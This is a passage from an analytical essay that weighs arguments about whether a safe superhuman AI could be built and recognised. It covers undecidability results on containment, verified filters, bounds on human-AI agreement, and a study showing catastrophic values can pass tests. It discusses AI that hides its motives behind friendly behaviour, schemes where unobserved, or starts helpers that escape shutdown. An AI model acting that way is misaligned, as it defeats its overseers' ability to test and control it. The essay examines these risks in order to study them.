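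The final objection is that the theory can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it "over and over and over" to sound friendly. They also say that most goals that would lead an AI to play a friendly role would turn out badly if it pursued them hard enough. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Many possible goals could lead someone to share cookies, and most of them may not be generous, but we don't conclude that the coworker is a poisoner.

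This is effective against the claim about most goals, which again relies on counting possibilities without considering how likely training is to produce each. It is less effective against the point about friendly behaviour. We trust the colleague partly because we know a great deal about human beings, who share a brain architecture and usually don't poison one another, whereas we have only a few years' experience of language models. Another reader added that some kinds of deception may require abilities that present models lack, so both sides would expect not to see them yet. That is a fair defence, but it also means that the good behaviour of present models can't count against the theory, so nobody should be very confident in it.

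This stems from a disagreement about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a sharp line between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after, and argue that methods tested only before that point have to work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues expect a middle stage in which people can find problems and fix them. They compare AI systems at that stage to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They add that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it.

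Even a clear failure could fit both accounts. Suppose a developer's internal tests show that a new model doesn't reliably keep to the tasks it's permitted to do, and the developer cancels the release. Barnett and colleagues could say that the developer found the fault in time. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an experienced developer had still trained a capable model that didn't reliably do something the developer plainly wanted.

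The evidence about present models comes from only a few cases, but it favours Barnett and colleagues. We can partly predict what training produces, and most of its failures look human. We can infer much less from this evidence about AI far beyond human ability, which is the book's subject.

### What a well-behaved model proves

If a current model behaves well in every test its developers give it, then at least one mind at that level of capability behaves well under the conditions tested. This refutes the claim that no AI able to hold a conversation or write a program could also be polite, honest and helpful in ordinary use.

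The agent in CoinRun behaved perfectly only in levels with the coin at the far right. A model that is safe partly because it can't carry out a long, complicated plan may not be safe once it can. Good behaviour in tests may also have more than one cause, which makes it hard to recognise a safe design even when we have one.

Many well-behaved models support a stronger conclusion than one does. Laplace's rule, which we used earlier for balls in a barrel, can give a rough idea of how much stronger. If developers trained 20 models separately by similar methods, and all 20 behaved well, the rule would put the probability that the next one will too at

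(20 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 21/22, or about 95 per cent

This claim is about what is typical of minds made in a particular way, which is more useful than any count of the whole space. But the rule assumes that the next model is drawn from the same population as the earlier ones. A much more capable model, trained by new methods and trusted with more power, comes from a different population. Each population may closely resemble the last if capabilities grow in small steps, and developers can keep checking. But if an AI can gain by turning against its developers only above some level of capability, the 20 earlier models were all below that level.

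## Whether a safe design could be recognised

If developers can't tell from the record of earlier models whether the next one is safe, they have to examine the new model itself. Suppose they have a hundred designs for an AI far more capable than people, and one of them is safe. To benefit from it, they have to identify it, either by studying the designs or by running them and watching what they do. Mathematicians have proved that both methods have limits, and people often mistake these results for proofs that no safe design exists.

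### No checker works for every program

Yampolskiy's scheme for listing all possible minds is limited by Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the letter X. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the code itself, such as its length.

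Whether a program will harm people is a question about what it does. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove the result for this case by turning a safety checker into a solver of the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a checker could take any program and its input, always finish, and correctly report whether running the program would harm people.
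2. Choose any program T and any input I. We want to know whether T ever stops when it runs on I.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
4. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops. It is therefore harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever.
5. Give the new program to the checker without running it. The checker's verdict tells us whether T stops.
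6. This works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so there is no such checker.

For example, T might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody has found such a number or proved that none exists, although mathematicians have been trying since 1742. Our new program would run this search and, if the search ever ended, open the gates of a dam. To judge whether the program is safe, the checker would have to determine whether such a number exists.

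### "Every" and "some"

Rice's theorem implies that for every checker, there is some program that it fails to judge correctly, but no single program makes every checker fail. Any given program is either harmful or harmless, so either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is right about it.

A stupid checker gives us no reason to trust its answer, but for many programs we can get an answer we have reason to trust. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone who reads the code can see what it will do. The response also points out that we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

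The theorem depends on some programs being safe. If every program were harmful, a checker that always answered "harmful" would never make a mistake. The same is true of any narrower class, such as superintelligent programs. So nobody can argue from the undecidability of their safety that all superintelligent programs are unsafe.

We can also let a checker answer "don't know". It could then be right whenever it gave a verdict, and developers could refuse to run any design it hadn't approved. Some safe designs would go unused, which may be acceptable. But this policy would be of little use for AI if the checker answered "don't know" for every highly capable design, and we can't tell from Rice's theorem whether it would.

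### Can a superintelligence be contained?

Alfonseca and colleagues think the problem is unavoidable for superintelligence. They imagine a control program that predicts whether running the AI will harm people, stops it if so, and otherwise lets it run. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and that at least one action open to it is harmful. Since no such control program works for every program, they conclude that containment is "incomputable".

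Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment is very demanding, because the control program has to allow everything harmless as well as block everything harmful. A more cautious program could block some harmless actions too, or at the extreme prevent the AI from running at all. They say that the best we can hope for in practice is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but some errors are worse than others, and a cautious program could make all its errors by blocking harmless actions.

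The assumption about running any program is also weaker than it looks. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. I could therefore work through the search for that even number by hand and resolve to open the dam if I ever finished, but people who know me can be fairly confident that I won't do this. CSER similarly argues that engineers could design AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. The problems we want AI to solve are not arbitrary either.

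Alfonseca and colleagues reply that engineers can already verify some restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that an AI that helps with epidemics or climate change has to take in the state of the whole world. They are right that present methods are far from able to verify such an AI, but this limit does not follow from the theorem. CSER agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

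Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with *busy beavers*. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that writes symbols on a tape. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols possible for its number of internal states and eventually stops. No general method recognises busy beavers. When the paper appeared, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case in 2024, so people can solve particular cases of an undecidable problem. But the difficulty grows quickly with the number of states. The six-state record holder that the paper cites writes more than 10^18267 symbols, and an AI is far more complicated than a six-state machine.

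Other accounts of this mathematics go further. The research institute IMDEA Networks, where one of the paper's co-authors works, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the researchers had shown "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI". *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) claims that the halting problem makes artificial agents "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". But a computer can easily predict the outcome of a program that prints "hello" and stops. Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful in their discussion. They observe that we run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident enough for practical purposes. They say computability theory cannot answer whether we could be equally confident about a superintelligence.

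### Building only what we can check

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, and proposes building AI only from parts that somebody has already checked. We would begin with a finite set of models and operations that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This would give us infinitely many systems, all with the property.

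Halting is the easiest property to preserve. An ordinary neural network adds, multiplies and applies simple functions in successive layers. Each operation takes a finite time, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. We could therefore verify such a network by trying every possible input and judging each answer. This would take about a million trials for a 20-bit input, but about 10^301 for a 1,000-bit input, which nobody could ever complete.

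Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. Suppose we have a program, called a *judge*, that correctly determines whether the network's answer to a given input is acceptable. The filter passes on acceptable answers and replaces all others with a stock answer that the judge approves. The whole system then never gives an unacceptable answer, and we can know this without understanding the network.

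This does construct a system that we can recognise as safe, provided that the judge is right. But Melo and colleagues assume that the judge exists and do not say how to build it. A judge is easy to write for a program that sorts lists, but a judge for an AI that designs economic policies would have to foresee how each policy would affect people. If we could do that reliably, we would have solved most of the problem already. The construction also needs an acceptable stock answer for every input. "I can't help with that" may be fine from a chatbot, but a driverless car in fast traffic has no equivalent.

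Judging safety is harder when a program calls a network repeatedly and acts on each answer, as AI agents do. The judge approves the answers one at a time, but a series of individually acceptable payments can still empty a bank account. The agent may also never stop, in which case there may be no final result to judge. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state within a manageable number of steps. A counter could force it to stop, or its utility function could include a penalty for running that eventually outweighs any reward. If the best possible result is worth 100, and the penalty starts at 1 and doubles every hour, then after seven hours the penalty is 128, more than any result is worth. We would still have to stop the agent from starting other programs that keep running without it. The 2015 shutdown designs had a similar problem with helpers that lacked off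 switches.

Safety may also be harder to preserve than halting when we combine parts, just as two medicines can each be safe alone but dangerous together. Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes a system's alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned, and that the check may still take too long. They add that the same methods could produce an AI that is provably misaligned.

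### From undecidable to misaligned

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) use the same mathematics in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* to draw a much stronger conclusion, that misalignment is inevitable. They argue that any generally intelligent AI must be computationally universal, meaning that it can run any program, and that nobody can fully predict such a system from outside. Any system we add to constrain it will have unprovable truths of its own, so they conclude that no finite series of controls can guarantee alignment.

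Imagine a program that runs any program we give it but replaces every letter in the output with a zero. It is computationally universal, and no general method can tell us whether it will ever print anything for a given input. Yet we can prove that it will never print a letter. A system can therefore be unpredictable in many ways and still be certain to avoid one particular thing. Avoiding catastrophe may well be much harder than avoiding letters, but universality alone doesn't make it impossible, so an argument that misalignment is inevitable needs some further reason why it can't be done.

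The published version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026), calls perfect alignment "mathematically unattainable", based on a proof that the controllability of agents is undecidable. Such a proof can rule out a method that works for every agent, but it can't show that every agent is misaligned, just as the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't show that every program runs forever. An AI can also fall short of perfect alignment without causing a catastrophe.

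Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose making use of misalignment by running many AI systems with different aims, so that no single one dominates. They argue in a preprint that the probability of all the systems turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. If ten agents each have an independent 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). More agents therefore help only if the harmless ones can restrain the harmful ones. The agents may not be independent either, since Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that shared biases in training data may explain why the models they tested gave similar responses.

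The experiment consisted of ten debates, each run once with commercial models and once with open ones, which anyone can download and modify. A human provocateur argued with the commercial models, while two open models given subversive instructions argued with the other open models. The open models changed their opinions more often and expressed a wider range of views, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard as a sign of resilience. But the experiment measured opinions and tone, and didn't test whether variety prevents harm. Models that a subversive agent can easily influence might make a group less safe.

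### How many messages agreement takes

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) measures how difficult alignment is by counting the messages that people and AI systems must exchange before they agree. The model has N agents, including both people and AI systems, and M tasks, each with at most D possible states. For each task, a function gives every state a number between 0 and 1, which could represent how good that state is. The agents begin with different beliefs about which states are likely. They count as agreeing when, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates of the function's average value differ by no more than ε on every task.

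Nayebi proves that, apart from constant factors, the number of messages they need is at most

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

For one person, one AI and one task, this reduces to D + 1/(ε² × δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. The first term, D, depends on how complicated the task is. A task with 40 yes/no features has 2^40 states, or about 1.1 trillion. At one message a second, that many messages would take about 35,000 years.

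The agents need so many messages mainly because they may start with different beliefs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had shown that two agents with the same initial beliefs need only about 1/(δ × ε²) messages, which is 1,000 in this example, however many states there are. People and AI systems can't count on needing so few, because they may start with different assumptions, as the two minds that drew balls from a barrel did.

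The formula is an upper limit, so fewer messages might be enough. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which he takes to show that nothing can speed up alignment when there are exponentially many tasks or agents. If the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, there are further exponential delays. These results are discouraging because they hold even for agents that are rational and want to cooperate, and real agents might not be like that.

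Such bounds cover whole classes of problems, however, and the hardest cases in a class may be unlike the ones we care about. A homeowner and a plumber can agree about a leaking pipe after a few sentences, although the house could be in trillions of states, because they share many assumptions and only a few features of the house matter. Nayebi says that alignment becomes more feasible when we can avoid the explosion in the number of states, or coordinate in ways that scale. A task with ten yes/no features, for example, has only 1,024 states, but we would have to know which ten features mattered. Nayebi's model also measures how long it takes to reach agreement with a willing AI, and we can't use it to recognise an unwilling one.

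### An AI that passes the test

Developers who can't prove that a design is safe can test it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what could still go wrong after an AI passes a very good test. In the simplest version of their model, the world has a finite number of states, and each has a value between 0 and 1 to people and another to the AI. The AI passes if the two values are equal for a large enough share of the states. It then acts on the world with some degree of power, k. Its values count as catastrophic if, as k grows without limit, the outcome becomes as bad for people as any state could be.

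Their example is a railway junction where two trains are approaching and an AI controls two switches. People would like both trains to go straight on. If both turn, they crash. The AI agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the crash the highest possible value. To see how power matters, we can use one of the formulas in the paper, which makes the probability of each setting proportional to e^(k × value to the AI) if all four start out equally likely:

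| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI | Probability at k = 0 | At k = 10 | At k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% | under 0.01% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 25% | 70% | over 99.99% |

This AI would fail a test that required agreement on more than three quarters of the settings. But a junction with 20 switches has about a million settings, and an AI could be right about all but one. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, some catastrophic AI will pass any test that allows even one disagreement.

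The result is milder if people regard some states as perfect. Suppose there are 1,000 states, and people give 100 of them the full value of 1 but don't merely divide the states into good and bad. A catastrophic AI then has to be wrong about all 100 and at least one other, because otherwise it might be satisfied with a state that people love. A test that allows disagreement on at most 10 per cent of states would therefore exclude every such AI. An AI that passed might still make things worse for people, depending on how it chose among its favourite states.

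In a version where the world varies continuously, however, no test of this kind is strict enough. Cross and colleagues give the AI human values with a thin spike added at the worst state, so that the AI ranks that state best. They can always make the spike thin enough for the AI's values to pass the test. If the spike takes up a billionth of the space, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it. A sufficiently powerful AI would still find it, because it searches for the states it values most.

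In a third version, the AI cares about everything people care about but weights them differently. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers. If it gives enough weight to the number of meals, it will buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. How bad the result can be depends on which combinations are physically possible. At least nobody could improve one of the things the AI cares about without making another worse.

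### Unsafe minds that merely exist

These are existence claims about unsafe minds. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that, on an optimistic reading, they have shown only that catastrophic values can pass our tests, not that such values are likely to arise. They also say the AI with the spike is not particularly natural. It resembles the mind with the little grey man under one transistor. The possibility of an unsafe mind that passes our tests is no more reason to expect one than the possibility of a safe mind was to expect a safe one.

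Cross and colleagues suggest estimating how likely such minds are by assuming that training tends to produce simple values, but they note that the estimate would depend on the language used to measure simplicity. This tendency might make an arbitrary spike less likely, just as it presumably kept the agent in CoinRun from learning a long list of exceptions. But some disastrous exceptions are short, such as "what people value, except that the worst state counts as the best".

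An AI's mistakes may also not be scattered at random. The agent in CoinRun went wrong in the kind of level that its training had left out, and a scheming AI would disagree with us mainly where it thought it could get away with it. A high rate of agreement on the test is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would behave in the situations that matter most.

One response is to build AI that does less damage when its values are slightly wrong. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of its options instead of always taking the best one. Suppose an AI controls the junction with 20 switches and misjudges only one setting, which it ranks highest but which causes a crash. If it always takes its highest-ranked option, it will cause the crash the first time it acts. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1 per cent of settings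 will cause it about once in 10,500 choices. That is a great improvement, but if it sets the switches once a minute, we should still expect a crash after about a week.
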